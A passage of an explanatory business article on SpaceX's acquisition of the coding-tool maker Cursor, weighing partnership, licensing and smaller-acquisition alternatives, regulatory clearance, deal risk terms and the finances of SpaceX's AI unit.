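SpaceX could have relied on its own coding agent, which was already close to release in April. Google took this route with Antigravity, a coding tool it launched in November 2025. Google runs it on its own models and chips. Ashley wrote that SpaceX was paying $10 billion to assemble a less complete version of what Google already owned. Anthropic had also succeeded with its own tool, Claude Code, but it started with one of the best coding models, which gave programmers a reason to try a new tool. xAI had no such model, so if it had built alone, it would have had to win users and improve Grok at the same time.

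A partnership was a more realistic alternative. SpaceX and Cursor released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 before the purchase closed, which showed that they could train good models together as separate companies. SpaceX could also have offered computing power, which Cursor badly needed, in exchange for a longer partnership. At the rent Anthropic pays, 100,000 GPUs cost about $4.6 billion a year, so $50 billion would have covered that many GPUs for almost 11 years.

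A partnership would also have been less likely to alarm Cursor's suppliers. OpenAI gave notice in August under a change-of-control clause, which a partnership would not have triggered. SpaceX could have bought a minority stake as well, to benefit if Cursor did well. A 10% stake at the price of the planned funding round would have cost $5 billion.

A partnership would have given SpaceX no lasting control over Cursor, which could have ended the data sharing, favoured other companies' models or sold itself to a competitor. Granda thought the $10 billion fee would have greatly strengthened Cursor against GitHub and the large AI companies, so SpaceX might have financed a rival. Ownership also helps to keep staff. Benzinga noted that some Cursor employees who held shares had signed "revest agreements", which companies commonly use to make part of an employee's pay depend on staying.

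These are good reasons to want control, but it is hard to show that they are worth $50 billion. SpaceX got its most visible technical benefits from the partnership, and much of what it gained by owning Cursor was the power to decide how to promote Grok to Cursor's users. It can't promote Grok too aggressively without driving them away.

Licensing Cursor's technology would have been cheaper. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its engineers, without buying the company. A similar deal could have given SpaceX Cursor's harness and part of its team, but not its customers or a continuing supply of usage data, which were two of the main reasons for the purchase.

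SpaceX could also have bought a smaller company. Cognition, which owns Devin and Windsurf, had run-rate revenue of $492 million in April. At 20 times revenue, it would have cost just under $10 billion, about what SpaceX would have had to pay Cursor if it decided not to buy it. Cognition's owners might have wanted more or refused to sell, and the business was about a sixth the size of Cursor at the time. But before April, when SpaceX owed Cursor nothing, buying Cognition would have let it pursue the same strategy with much less money at risk.

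CNBC reported that Microsoft considered buying Cursor but decided not to bid, according to Ashley. This isn't strong evidence that $60 billion was too much, because Microsoft already sold GitHub Copilot to many of the same companies and would have gained fewer new customers from Cursor than SpaceX did. Ashley thought that the cost of combining the businesses and the conflict with Copilot had deterred Microsoft. Regulators might also have objected to a merger between two direct competitors. Still, Microsoft's decision left SpaceX with one fewer wealthy rival to outbid, which makes the 20% premium a little harder to explain.

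### Regulatory clearance and SpaceX's finances since

The merger could not close until the waiting period under American merger law had ended and any other required competition authorities had approved it. The agreement allowed 270 days for this, with extensions of up to 180 more, but SpaceX needed only 59. In-depth American merger investigations usually take much longer, so regulators probably saw little reason for one. xAI had few customers for coding tools, so the purchase removed hardly any existing competition.

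SpaceX took on most of the risk of a delay or failure. Capital Brief reported that it would have owed Cursor $4 billion if competition authorities blocked the merger, and $10 billion if the deal collapsed in certain other circumstances.

The agreement also made it hard for SpaceX to withdraw if Cursor lost its suppliers. A buyer can usually cancel if something seriously damages the target before closing, but SpaceX and Cursor agreed, with limited exceptions, not to count damage that the merger itself did to Cursor's relationships with suppliers or "model partners". If Anthropic had stopped supplying Claude in July because of the merger, SpaceX would probably still have had to complete the purchase, a risk it evidently knew about and accepted.

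The AI unit's losses grew quickly before the purchase and then shrank. The unit lost $6.36 billion in 2025, about four times its $1.56 billion loss in 2024, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. It lost another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but its loss fell by about half, to $1.26 billion, in the second. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) reported that SpaceX as a whole had revenue of $7.8 billion that quarter, up 91.9% from a year earlier and well above analysts' forecasts.

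The lease to Anthropic, which began in May, probably explains much of this improvement. Cursor played no part in it, because SpaceX did not own Cursor until August. In October SpaceX announced its first operating profit as a public company, for a quarter that included Cursor for less than seven weeks. Cursor probably contributed little to that profit, because its revenue was a small part of SpaceX's total and its direct costs had recently been about as high as its revenue.

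SpaceX's accounts may eventually show more clearly whether it overpaid. SpaceX expected to record most of the price as goodwill, the amount a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can identify separately. American accounting rules require companies to check at least once a year whether goodwill has lost value. If Cursor turns out to be worth much less than SpaceX paid, SpaceX will have to report the difference as a loss.
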